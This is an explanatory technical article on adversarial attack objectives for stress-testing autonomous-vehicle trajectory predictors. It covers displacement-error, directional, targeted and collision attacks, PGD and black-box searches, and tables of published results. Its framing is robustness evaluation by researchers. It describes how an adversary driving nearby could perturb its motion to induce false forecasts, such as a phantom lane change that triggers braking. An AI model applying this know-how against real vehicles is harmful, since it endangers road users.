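# Attack objectives for stress-testing trajectory predictors: displacement error, lateral and longitudinal deviation, targeted trajectories and predicted collisions

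## How a trajectory predictor is attacked

A trajectory predictor, also called a motion forecaster, predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An autonomous vehicle needs these predictions to plan a path through space that other road users may also occupy. In a typical system, perception software detects and tracks surrounding objects, the predictor extends their tracks into the future, and a planner uses these predicted tracks to decide whether to carry on, yield or brake. The vehicle that runs this software is called the ego vehicle.

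Most current predictors are neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. Making such a change on purpose is called an adversarial attack. Researchers use attacks mostly as a stress test, to find out how badly a model can go wrong before anyone relies on it on the road. To attack a trajectory predictor, they usually change the past motion of one road user. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust predictor as one whose output stays consistent when the past motion shifts slightly, and uses "adversarial robustness" for the case where the shift is the worst one possible within some limit. An attack searches for the worst shift by maximising or minimising a quantity called the attack objective, so the choice of objective determines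 which failures the attack looks for.

### The forecasting task

The predictor receives the positions of all $N$ road users in the scene over the last $H$ time steps. These past positions are the history. It returns positions for the next $T$ time steps, the horizon. For road user $i$, with time 0 as the moment of prediction,

$$X_i = \{x_i(-H+1), \dots, x_i(0)\}, \qquad Y_i = \{y_i(1), \dots, y_i(T)\}.$$

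Here $X_i$ is the history and $Y_i$ is the ground truth, the trajectory that the road user then followed in the recorded data. The predicted trajectory $\hat{Y}_i$ covers the same time steps as $Y_i$, and ordinary testing measures the distance between the two. Some models also take speeds, headings or a lane map as input.

A road user's past motion is often compatible with more than one future. A car approaching a junction at a steady speed, for example, may turn or go straight on. Many predictors therefore return $K$ alternative trajectories for each road user, and papers differ in how they reduce these to a single error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked a widely used predictor called Trajectron++ and kept only its most probable trajectory. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) drew 100 equally likely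 trajectories from the same model and averaged the error over all of them. An attack that moved only the most probable trajectory would therefore produce a much larger error under the first method than under the second.

Four predictors turn up repeatedly in this literature:

- *Trajectron++*, by Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), links road users in a graph and forecasts accelerations and steering rates, which it converts into paths that a vehicle could drive.
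- *GRIP++*, by Li, Ying and Chuah (2019), also works on a graph of nearby road users and returns one trajectory for each of them in a single pass.
- FQA, from *Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction with Fuzzy Query Attention*, by Kamra, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), starts from constant velocity and adds a learned correction for the road user's own intent and the influence of its neighbours.
- *AgentFormer*, by Yuan, Weng and colleagues (2021), is a transformer network that can relate any road user at any past moment to any other, and it forecasts all their futures jointly.

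Most of the recordings come from four datasets. The table gives the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for the first three and that Schumann and colleagues used for L-GAP.

| Dataset | Traffic | History | Horizon | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | City streets, with maps | 4 steps (2 s) | 12 steps (6 s) | 2 |
| Apolloscape | City streets | 6 steps (3 s) | 6 steps (3 s) | 2 |
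| NGSIM | The US-101 and I-80 freeways | 15 steps (3 s) | 25 steps (5 s) | 5 |
| L-GAP | Driving simulator: left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle | 12 steps (1.2 s) | 12 steps (1.2 s) | 10 |

The prediction horizon matters when comparing papers, because a four-metre error is much stranger after 1.2 seconds than after six.

### The threat model

Zhang and colleagues consider an adversary who drives one car, the attacking vehicle, close to the ego vehicle. The adversary does not tamper with the ego vehicle's sensors or software, and can influence the forecast only through how the attacking vehicle moves. In their opening example, the attacking vehicle drives straight in its own lane with slight irregularities, the predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change, and the ego vehicle brakes. On a highway, this could cause a rear-end collision.

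The irregularities are the perturbation, written $\delta$. If $X_{\text{att}}$ is the recorded history of the attacking vehicle, the predictor receives

$$\tilde{X}_{\text{att}} = X_{\text{att}} + \delta$$

together with the unchanged histories of everyone else, and returns a new prediction. An optimiser computes the objective from that prediction, adjusts $\delta$, runs the predictor again, and repeats this until the objective stops improving or the allotted rounds run out.

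In most experiments, researchers take a recorded scene, edit one vehicle's history and run the model. A real adversary would have to plan the motion before knowing what the neighbouring vehicles will do. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this limitation on 75 Apolloscape scenes with GRIP++. Their simulated adversary used forecasts of the neighbours' motion instead of their true motion, and the model's prediction errors were still 95% as large as with perfect knowledge. The model's forecast for the attacking vehicle depends mostly on that vehicle's own track, so mistakes about the neighbours weaken the attack only slightly.

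Repeated predictions are harder to attack than a single one. The ego vehicle makes a new forecast at every time step, and each past position of the attacking vehicle belongs to several overlapping histories, so one perturbation has to work for all of them. On Apolloscape, an attack on a single prediction raised the average displacement error (ADE, the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the horizon) by 239%, while an attack that had to work for three seconds raised it by 142%. The main results of both Zhang and colleagues and Schumann and colleagues concern the easier case of single predictions.

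Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients and so needs its internal parameters, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Outsiders would seldom have the parameters of a commercial system, but developers testing their own model always have them, so a white-box attack can be a sensible stress test even when a real attacker is unlikely to be able to carry it out. Perturbations also transfer between models to some extent. Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that about 90% of the perturbed trajectories they computed against one model also raised the error of another.

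### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box search. It needs a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that falls as the attack improves. If the goal is to increase an error, the loss is the negative of that error. PGD also needs a set $C$ of permitted perturbations, such as those that move each past position by at most a metre.

1. Set the perturbation to zero, as Schumann and colleagues do, or to random values, as Zhang and colleagues do.
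2. Add the perturbation to the history, run the predictor and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. For every coordinate of every past position, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate moves. Training a network involves much the same calculation, except that training adjusts the network's weights, and the attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input.
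4. Take a small step against the gradient, with step size $\alpha$: $\hat{\delta}^{m-1} = \delta^{m-1} - \alpha^{m-1}\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}$, where $m$ counts the rounds.
5. The step may have led outside the permitted set, so project the result back to the nearest permitted perturbation: $\delta^{m} = \arg\min_{v \in C} \lVert v - \hat{\delta}^{m-1} \rVert$.
6. Go back to step 2. Both groups allow 100 rounds.

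Suppose the limit is one metre in each direction and, after a gradient step, one past position is 0.3 m forward and 1.4 m left of its original location. The projection replaces this with the nearest permitted displacement, 0.3 m forward and 1.0 m left. Zhang and colleagues use a cruder variant that multiplies the entire perturbation by the largest factor (at most 1) that satisfies every limit. Here that factor is about 0.71, so the forward displacement also shrinks to 0.21 m. The displacements of all other past positions shrink by the same factor, so one position over the limit weakens the whole attack.

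Repeating the gradient step can make the attack much stronger. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes only one step. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares it with PGD. For one network at one crossing, the ADE rose from about 0.05 on clean input to 1.13 under the single-step attack and 3.24 under PGD, nearly three times the single-step error. PGD can also miss the worst error, because it follows the local slope and can get stuck where every small step weakens the attack. The error it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst error within the limits, and a weak attack result is poor evidence that the model is safe.

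### Searching without gradients

Zhang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation (PSO) when a predictor contains operations with no usable gradient or when the tester has no access to the model's internals. PSO keeps a group of candidate perturbations, called particles, and runs the predictor on each one to compute its objective. Each particle then moves by a combination of its previous motion, a pull towards the best perturbation it has found, and a pull towards the best that any particle has found. With 10 particles and up to 100 rounds, one attack takes up to roughly a thousand runs of the predictor.

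On Apolloscape, PSO and PGD produced very similar errors, although the PGD perturbations were smaller overall. Zhang and colleagues explain that the search is easy because an Apolloscape history has six positions with two coordinates each, so the optimiser chooses only twelve numbers, all within tight limits. Schumann and colleagues later called PSO potentially slow and unreliable, citing earlier work, and Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DTP-Attack* that hard limits on the perturbation trap this kind of search in local optima. These criticisms are compatible with the Apolloscape result, which comes from one dataset with a short history. An NGSIM history would already require the optimiser to choose thirty numbers.

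DTP-Attack is another black-box search, but its optimiser uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether the objective exceeds a chosen threshold. It starts from a perturbation that already succeeds and works back towards the original history, alternating sideways steps with inward ones and keeping only those after which the answer is still yes. It therefore minimises the size of the perturbation, with the objective as a constraint. Li and colleagues report that perturbations below 0.45 m made the forecast show a false manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts. The reduction in access is probably smaller than "yes-or-no" suggests, because a trajectory predictor outputs coordinates and someone still has to compare them with the ground truth to work out the answer.

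### Objective, constraint and metric

An attack's designer must choose an objective, a constraint and an evaluation metric, whatever the search method. Papers often conflate the three. The objective is the quantity that the search optimizes. The constraint limits which perturbations the search may use. The evaluation metric is the quantity that researchers report afterwards.

The attack objective and the evaluation metric are often the same formula. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, maximise ADE and report it, and Zhang and colleagues use each of six error measures in both roles. This is a reasonable way to measure how far the search can push one quantity, but it doesn't show whether anything else went wrong. In their 2025 experiments, Schumann and colleagues separate the objective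 from the metric by running four objectives and reporting eight measures, including the rate of predicted collisions and the acceleration a real car would need to follow the perturbed motion. This separation is not yet the norm; Hagenus and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on robustness in trajectory prediction and found mostly ADE and final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last step of the horizon. They object that a large ADE need not lead to any concrete consequence such as a crash.

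The constraint can change a result as much as the model does. When Zhang and colleagues cut the permitted displacement on Apolloscape from 1 m to 0.2 m, the rise in ADE fell from 239% to 86%, with the same models and the same objective. A constraint can also hide inside the loss. In the 2025 work, Schumann and colleagues add a penalty that grows without bound as a perturbed position approaches 0.9 m from the original path, so the optimiser handles objective and constraint in a single formula. (Whether a real car could drive the perturbed track at all is a further limit, which some attacks impose and others do not.)

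Searches that rely on continuous scores, rather than yes-or-no answers, seem able to target false manoeuvres, although Li and colleagues write that they can only degrade accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had already used both PGD and PSO to push forecasts left, right, forwards and backwards, with essentially the same formula for directional error that DTP-Attack uses. PGD needs a loss with a usable gradient and PSO does not, but neither method restricts what the loss can measure.

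The objectives in the literature fall into four families:

- Displacement error attacks push the prediction as far as possible from the ground truth, in whatever direction works.
- Lateral and longitudinal attacks push it one chosen way relative to the true direction of travel: left, right, forwards or backwards.
- Targeted attacks pull it towards a particular trajectory that the attacker picked in advance.
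- Collision attacks bring in the ego vehicle's path, either to make the model predict a crash that will not happen (a false positive collision) or to make it predict a safe path when a crash is coming (a false negative collision).

### Two wrong forecasts of the same car

A small invented scene lets us compare these families by hand. A car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second. The ego vehicle is slightly behind it in the lane to its left, moving a little faster. Each position has two coordinates in metres, first the distance along the road and then the distance to the left of the centre of the car's lane. The lanes are 3.7 m wide, about the width of an urban lane in the datasets Zhang and colleagues used.

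| Time | True position of the car | Ego vehicle | Attacked prediction A | Attacked prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (5, 3.7) | (10, 0.5) | (8, 0) |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (17, 3.7) | (20, 1.3) | (16, 0) |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (29, 3.7) | (30, 3.7) | (24, 0) |

The car is the attacking vehicle, and A and B are forecasts that two different perturbations of its history might produce. In prediction A, the car keeps its speed and drifts left into the ego vehicle's lane. In prediction B, it stays in its own lane and slows to 8 metres per second. The real car does neither, and the ground truth is the same for both forecasts. Each forecast is a single trajectory ($K = 1$), so no averaging over trajectories is needed.

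## Displacement error attacks

The simplest attack objectives are the two errors that ordinary testing already reports, ADE and FDE. For an attacking vehicle with $K$ predicted trajectories, Schumann and colleagues define them as

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}(t)-y(t)\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}(T)-y(T)\rVert ,$$

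where the double bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. The loss for PGD is then $-\text{ADE}$ or $-\text{FDE}$.

Prediction A misses the car's true position by 0.5 m, 1.3 m and 3.7 m, which gives an ADE of 1.83 m and an FDE of 3.7 m. Prediction B misses by 2 m, 4 m and 6 m, which gives an ADE of 4.0 m and an FDE of 6.0 m. An attack that maximises either measure would therefore select B over A. But A is the worse forecast for a passenger in the ego vehicle, because it ends one metre from where the ego vehicle will be at that moment, while B leaves the ego vehicle room to drive past.

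### Where the gradient points

Write $e(t) = \hat{y}(t) - y(t)$ for the error of one predicted point. The length of $e(t)$ grows fastest when the point moves directly away from the truth, in the direction of the unit vector $u(t) = e(t)/\lVert e(t)\rVert$. The attack can't move predicted points directly, only the history, so the chain rule brings in the matrix $J_t$, which holds the rate at which predicted point $t$ moves as each past coordinate changes. For a single trajectory,

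$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^{\top}u(t), \qquad \nabla_{\delta}\,\text{FDE} = J_T^{\top}u(T).$$

ADE gives every predicted point the same weight, $1/T$, regardless of its error. In prediction B, the gradient of ADE is therefore as large at the point that is 2 m off as at the point that is 6 m off. FDE has a gradient only at the last point, and the other points move only because the network's outputs are coupled. A forecast that swerved into the next lane but returned to the true position by the third second would have an FDE of zero.

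Unlike ADE and FDE, squared error has a gradient proportional to the error, so a point that is 6 m off counts three times as much as one that is 2 m off. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* takes its gradients from the squared error over the whole horizon, then reports ADE and FDE. Its attack objective is therefore similar to ADE but gives more weight to the late steps.

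Equal weight doesn't mean equal movement, since $J_t$ usually grows with $t$. Take the crudest possible predictor, a rule that reads the car's speed off the last two observed positions and extends it in a straight line. If a perturbation moves the last position 0.1 m forward and the position before it 0.1 m back, the car seems to cover 0.2 m more per time step than it really does. The forecast is 0.3 m off after one step, 0.5 m after two and 1.3 m after six. Late points therefore contribute most of the ADE gradient anyway, and the FDE gradient consists of the most responsive point alone, undiluted by the early ones. (Schumann and colleagues give roughly this explanation for finding that an attack on FDE sometimes raised ADE more than an attack on ADE did.)

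The direction $u(t)$ is a bigger problem than the weights. It points from the truth towards the current prediction, so each step enlarges the existing error. Suppose the clean forecast ends 0.2 m to the right of the truth, and the permitted perturbations could move its end point at most 1 m further right but up to 4 m left. The best attack moves it left and reaches an FDE of 3.8 m. However, a small step left would first reduce the error, so the gradient points right and the search stops at 1.2 m. This is a local optimum, but the result alone does not show whether it is the true worst case. If the clean forecast is exactly right, $u(t)$ is undefined.

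Zhang and colleagues start the search from a random perturbation, which helps a little because it may move the forecast to the other side of the true trajectory before the first gradient step. Running the search from several random starts and keeping the perturbation that produces the largest error helps more, but takes proportionally more computation.

In some scenes the prediction error is large even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues show a car braking for a stop sign while all three of their predictors forecast a steady speed, and another car turning right after a history that gives little sign of the turn. An ADE attack on the first scene would tend to push the forecast even further past the stop line. This would raise the error, but a tester would learn little about the model beyond what the clean forecast had already shown.

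### More than one predicted trajectory

Suppose a predictor returned three alternatives for the invented scene, A with a probability of 50%, B with 30%, and a trajectory C with 20% that is on average 0.2 m from the truth. The same output then has a mean ADE of 2.01 m over the three trajectories, an ADE of 1.83 m for the most likely one, and an ADE of 0.2 m for the best one.

The mean error over all predicted trajectories, as in the formulas above, measures how far off the forecast is as a whole, which is relevant if the planner considers every alternative. However, it is a slightly awkward objective for a gradient search. If two predicted trajectories lie 0.5 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of the true one, moving both 0.1 m to the left changes their errors to 0.6 m and 0.4 m and leaves the mean unchanged. To increase the mean, the search must either move the trajectories apart or shift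 them far enough that both lie on the same side of the true one.

Zhang et al. and Li et al. score only the most likely trajectory. This suits a planner that acts on a single forecast, and it detects changes in ranking that the plain mean misses. If a perturbation swapped the probabilities of A and B without moving either trajectory, the score would rise from 1.83 m to 4.0 m, while the mean and lowest errors would stay the same. A gradient search can also miss such a swap, because it follows only the coordinates of the trajectory currently ranked most likely, not the probabilities that determine the ranking.

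Prediction benchmarks often report the best of $K$ instead,

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}(t)-y(t)\rVert ,$$

which tests whether at least one alternative still covers what the car is going to do. To raise it, an attack has to move every trajectory away from the truth, so a model that scatters its forecasts widely will look robust even if the accurate one has a negligible probability. None of the attack results below use it. A developer whose clean benchmark scores are best-of-$K$ figures should not set them beside attack results that use the mean or the most likely trajectory.

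### The experiments of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues (2022) still provide the most detailed ADE and FDE results. They trained FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes, and drew 100 random scenes from each dataset. Only nuScenes has maps that Trajectron++ can use, so they also tested a version of the model with maps on that dataset, making ten combinations of model and dataset. In every scene, they ran a separate white-box attack for each of six objectives, including ADE and FDE.

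Zhang and colleagues let each past position move by at most 1 m, which is the room on either side of a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane. They also kept the speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. The resulting limits they list differ a lot between datasets. Longitudinal acceleration may reach 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM. Rows from different datasets therefore differ in how much freedom the attack had, as well as in their horizons.

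| Predictor | Dataset | ADE, clean → attacked (m) | Rise in ADE | FDE, clean → attacked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 → 7.14 | 262% | 3.18 → 10.74 |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 → 9.24 | 27% | 12.8 → 16.5 |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 → 8.32 | 52% | 10.3 → 15.4 |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 → 5.64 | 138% | 3.82 → 8.78 |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 → 7.05 | 30% | 9.45 → 12.2 |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 → 7.83 | 48% | 10.0 → 14.4 |
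| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 → 7.11 | 443% | 2.28 → 10.8 |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 → 9.64 | 317% | 4.49 → 16.9 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 → 8.73 | 64% | 11.2 → 17.1 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 → 6.81 | 153% | 5.39 → 11.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the attacks raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. Averaging the percentage increases in the ten rows gives 153% and 134%. An average of percentages depends heavily on the rows with small clean errors. Averaging the errors in metres before computing the increase gives 97% for ADE and 85% for FDE.

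Under attack, Trajectron++ on Apolloscape and FQA on NGSIM have almost the same ADE, 7.11 m and 7.05 m. This is a rise of 443% for Trajectron++ but only 30% for FQA, mostly because FQA's error was already more than five metres before the attack. The two attacked errors are also not directly comparable, because the prediction horizon is three seconds on Apolloscape and five on NGSIM. GRIP++ on NGSIM has the smallest percentage rise in the table, but this is weak evidence of robustness because its clean error is already larger than the attacked error of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape.

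For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, adding the map lowers the clean ADE from 5.31 m to 2.69 m and the attacked ADE from 8.73 m to 6.81 m. Zhang and colleagues conclude that maps improve robustness, because the attack can't alter the map and the model relies less on the features that the attack can alter. But the attack raises the error by more with the map (4.12 m, or 153%) than without it (3.42 m, or 64%). So whether the map makes the model more robust depends on whether robustness means a low error under attack or a small change from the clean error. For a car on the road, a low error under attack seems more useful, and readers can't see it if a paper reports only percentages.

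On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ has the lowest ADE on clean data but FQA has the lowest ADE under attack, so good accuracy on clean data did not guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute FQA's robustness to its reliance on the last two observed positions, which means that perturbing earlier positions has little effect. Trajectron++ also takes speeds and accelerations as input, and these change when any past position is perturbed.

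Before the attack, ADE on Apolloscape was 31% higher in scenes with strong acceleration than in calmer ones. After the attack, it was 20% higher. Removing half or all of the other road users left prediction errors under attack about the same.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

These numbers are four years old, and the three predictors are older. Later papers use the same two objectives, but most attack Trajectron++ again, so their results are more informative about newer attacks than about newer predictors.

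In their 2025 experiments, Schumann and colleagues used ADE as the objective for three attacks on Trajectron++ on L-GAP, and the resulting errors differed by a factor of 16 depending on the attack's constraints. The clean ADE over the 1.2-second horizon was 0.115 m. An attack that moved the car's past positions freely within 0.9 m raised it to 4.045 m, about 35 times the clean value, but the perturbed histories required accelerations that no car can produce. When the attack altered the car's acceleration and steering instead, the ADE reached 1.030 m. When it also had to keep the car's future path close to the recorded one, the ADE reached 0.250 m, which is more than double the clean value but would hardly affect a planner.

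In 2026, Schumann and colleagues added a newer predictor, ADAPT, published by Aydemir, Akan and Güney in 2023, and a second dataset, rounD, which consists of recordings from German roundabouts. They ran ADE attacks under three limits on how far the history may move. The results without any defence were:

| Predictor | Dataset | Clean ADE (m) | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
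| Trajectron++ | L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT | L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++ | rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT | rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On rounD, Trajectron++ is far less accurate than ADAPT under attack, although it is far more accurate on clean data. At the 1 m limit, its ADE rises by more than 5,000%, compared with 39% for ADAPT. Its small clean error inflates the percentage, but it also does much worse in metres, with 6.3 m against 0.7 m for ADAPT. Most of the damage occurs at the 0.25 m limit, and raising the limit to 1 m adds only about a quarter to it. On L-GAP, the same model loses most of its accuracy between 0.5 m and 1 m, so testing a single limit would have described either case poorly. The small dip in ADAPT's error between 0.25 m and 0.5 m can't be real, because the looser limit allows every perturbation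 that the tighter one allows. Either the search missed the worst case or the sampling noise is larger than a millimetre.

Clean baselines also differ between papers. Trajectron++ on L-GAP has a clean ADE of 0.115 m in the 2025 experiments and 0.473 m in the 2026 ones, perhaps because the training or the horizon differed. On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues measured a clean ADE of 1.31 m for the same model and Li and colleagues measured 1.00 m, using the same history and horizon but their own scenes. An attacked error of 7.11 m is a 443% rise from the 1.31 m baseline but would be a 611% rise from 1.00 m.

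Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2 and FDE by 1.8 to 3.9 on nuScenes and Apolloscape. These factors should be read differently from the others, because DTP-Attack keeps shrinking the perturbation until the error is close to a preset threshold, so a higher threshold would have produced higher factors. On Apolloscape, they set the ADE threshold at 3.5 m, and the attacked errors were 4.23 m for Trajectron++ and 4.68 m for GRIP++. The size of the perturbation is more informative. It was largest for Trajectron++ with a map, at 0.45 m. That model's attacked ADE averaged 4.05 m, below the 7.5 m threshold for nuScenes. If the same threshold applied to it, the attack must have fallen short in nearly half the scenes or more.

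The largest relative rises of 2026 outside rounD are in *Real-Time Evaluation*, which covers three networks at three crossings. All nine combinations had a clean ADE and FDE below 0.09 m, and PGD raised the ADE to between 3.2 m and 3.9 m and the FDE to between 5.2 m and 8.0 m. However, the setting differs considerably from the others because the networks predict the ego vehicle's own path, and the attack may change each of their 97 input values by up to 0.05, whatever the value represents. A change of 0.05 is trivial for a distance in metres, but it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m when applied to a lane curvature per metre.

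### Reading a large or a small error

A small worst-case ADE, if established, is a strong result because it also limits other errors. The average error in any chosen direction, such as left or forwards, can't exceed the ADE, because the part of an error that lies along one direction is never longer than the error itself. No single predicted point can be off by more than $T$ times the ADE. With an ADE of 0.25 m and twelve time steps, one point could be 3 m off, but only if every other point were exactly right. A small ADE under PGD alone doesn't show that the worst-case ADE is small, since PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

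A large attacked ADE shows that the forecast is sensitive to its input, at least if the recorded future is still the right answer after the perturbation. This measure is useful for finding fragile models quickly, and it requires no information about the ego vehicle, the map or the attacker's intentions. Some of the sensitivity is unavoidable, because any model that infers speed from positions amplifies errors in those positions. The straight-line rule described earlier turned 0.1 m of perturbation into 1.3 m of final error. With the full 1 m perturbation, it would reach an ADE of 8 m and an FDE of 13 m over an Apolloscape horizon, worse than any of the three neural networks, although the limits on acceleration would rule out so abrupt a jump. It would help to run the same attack on a simple rule like this one and report how much better or worse the network does.

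Displacement error also has no direction. Reflecting prediction A so that the car drifts right, away from the ego vehicle, leaves the scores at 1.83 m and 3.7 m. The scores would also be the same whether the ego vehicle was alongside or half a kilometre away, because the formulas don't use its position.

An attack can increase displacement error without making predicted collisions with the ego vehicle more frequent. In the L-GAP experiments, Schumann and colleagues raised the ADE from 0.115 m to 4.045 m, but the share of predicted trajectories that collided with the ego vehicle fell from 1.5% to 0.7%, probably because the attack pushed many of the forecasts so far off that they missed it altogether. Cao et al. (2022) found a smaller discrepancy in *AdvDO*. Their attack, which generates only realistic motion, raised general error measures by more than 50% and measures designed to reflect what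 matters to the planner by 37%.

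## Lateral and longitudinal attacks

ADE and FDE measure the size of a forecast's error in metres but not its direction. The direction matters to the ego vehicle because a sideways error can look like a lane change and an error to the rear can look like braking. Lateral and longitudinal attacks maximise the error in one chosen direction: left, right, front or rear. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus et al., 2025) states that these attacks aim to falsely suggest behaviour such as a lane change or a large acceleration.

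### The signed deviation

The usual formula comes from Zhang and colleagues. For a single predicted trajectory it is

$$D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat{y}(t)-y(t)\bigr)^{\top} r(t).$$

The bracket holds the error at time step $t$, and $r(t)$ is a unit vector in the direction the attacker targets. Their dot product is the error's component in that direction, which is positive if the prediction is off in that direction and negative if it is off in the opposite direction. The loss for PGD is $-D_r$.

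Zhang and colleagues take the step from one true position to the next, $y(t+1)-y(t)$, as the forward direction. Scaled to length one, this gives $d(t) = (d_1, d_2)$, and the four arrows are

$$r_{\text{front}} = (d_1, d_2), \quad r_{\text{rear}} = (-d_1, -d_2), \quad r_{\text{left}} = (-d_2, d_1), \quad r_{\text{right}} = (d_2, -d_1).$$

(The last step of the horizon therefore needs one recorded position beyond it.)

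In the invented scene, the car drives straight along the first coordinate, so front is $(1, 0)$ and left is $(0, 1)$ at every step. Prediction A is 0.5 m, 1.3 m and 3.7 m too far left, which gives a left deviation of 1.83 m, a right deviation of −1.83 m, and zero for front and rear. Prediction B falls 2 m, 4 m and 6 m short, so its rear deviation is 4.0 m and its lateral deviation is zero. A's left deviation and B's rear deviation equal their respective ADEs because each prediction's error lies entirely in one direction. An ADE attack would select B over A, but a left attack would select A.

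The signed deviation is also easier to optimise. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\delta} D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^{\top} r(t),$$

and $r(t)$ depends only on the recorded future, so it stays the same throughout the search. The gradients of ADE and FDE follow the current error instead, which is why the FDE attack in the earlier example went right and got stuck at 1.2 m. A left attack would head left from the first step and could reach 3.8 m. It also has a gradient when the clean forecast is exactly right. The search can still get stuck, since $J_t$ changes as the history changes. With several predicted trajectories, moving all of them 0.1 m to the left raises the mean left deviation by 0.1 m, whichever side of the truth they are on.

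However, errors with opposite signs cancel. Suppose another forecast, W, puts the car at (10, 2), (20, 0) and (30, −2). It is 2 m too far left after one second, correct after two, and 2 m too far right after three. Its ADE is 1.33 m, but its mean lateral deviation is zero, the same as for a perfect forecast, even though W crosses the lane boundaries on both sides. An attack that maximises left deviation is unlikely to produce W, so cancellation is a bigger problem when researchers use the signed deviation to evaluate clean forecasts or other attacks. Also reporting the mean absolute lateral error would reveal W's errors.

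The formula also ignores any error at right angles to the chosen direction. A forecast that is 2 m too far left and 10 m short at every step has a left deviation of 2 m, the same as one that is 2 m too far left but keeps pace with the car. Nor can one tell from this value whether the forecast resembles a lane change.

### How far the forecasts moved

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate attack for each direction on the same ten combinations of model and dataset used for the ADE and FDE attacks. The table gives the average deviation in metres before and after the attack.

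| Predictor | Dataset | Left | Right | Front | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | −0.01 → 2.65 | 0.01 → 2.38 | −0.02 → 4.80 | 0.02 → 5.49 |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | −0.18 → 1.10 | 0.18 → 0.31 | −5.30 → −3.76 | 5.30 → 5.85 |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 0.23 → 1.53 | −0.23 → 1.44 | −1.04 → 1.50 | 1.04 → 3.76 |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 0.05 → 2.10 | −0.05 → 1.86 | −0.39 → 3.11 | 0.39 → 3.84 |
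| FQA | NGSIM | 0.21 → 1.19 | −0.21 → 0.79 | −1.11 → 2.12 | 1.11 → 2.16 |
| FQA | nuScenes | 0.23 → 1.18 | −0.23 → 0.74 | −0.81 → 1.79 | 0.81 → 3.35 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 0.01 → 4.14 | −0.01 → 3.69 | −0.18 → 4.56 | 0.18 → 5.24 |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | −0.22 → 4.39 | 0.22 → 4.62 | −0.09 → 4.38 | 0.09 → 4.28 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | −0.33 → 2.10 | 0.33 → 2.68 | −1.57 → 2.25 | 1.57 → 5.01 |
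| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | −0.11 → 2.12 | 0.11 → 2.25 | −0.53 → 3.79 | 0.53 → 4.48 |

Zhang and colleagues report average deviations under attack of 2.03 m laterally and 3.84 m longitudinally, but the entries in their table average 2.16 m and 3.40 m. For Apolloscape, they report an average longitudinal deviation of 6.31 m, although none of their six entries for that dataset is above 5.49 m. They don't explain these differences, and the table seems more reliable.

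In both sets of averages, the attacks moved forecasts further longitudinally than laterally. This is partly because the constraint gave lateral attacks less freedom. On Apolloscape, the perturbed car could accelerate at up to 9.9 m/s² along its path but only 1.9 m/s² across it, and the lateral limit was also tighter on the other two datasets. Trajectron++ on NGSIM is an exception, with similar deviations of 4.3 m to 4.6 m in all four directions.

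Measured from the clean forecast, the front attacks moved the predictions more than the rear attacks did, by 3.56 m on average against 3.24 m. The rear attacks still have the higher average score, 4.35 m against 2.45 m, because all ten combinations already tended to predict too little progress on clean data, with an average rear deviation of 1.10 m. This bias adds to every rear score and reduces every front score.

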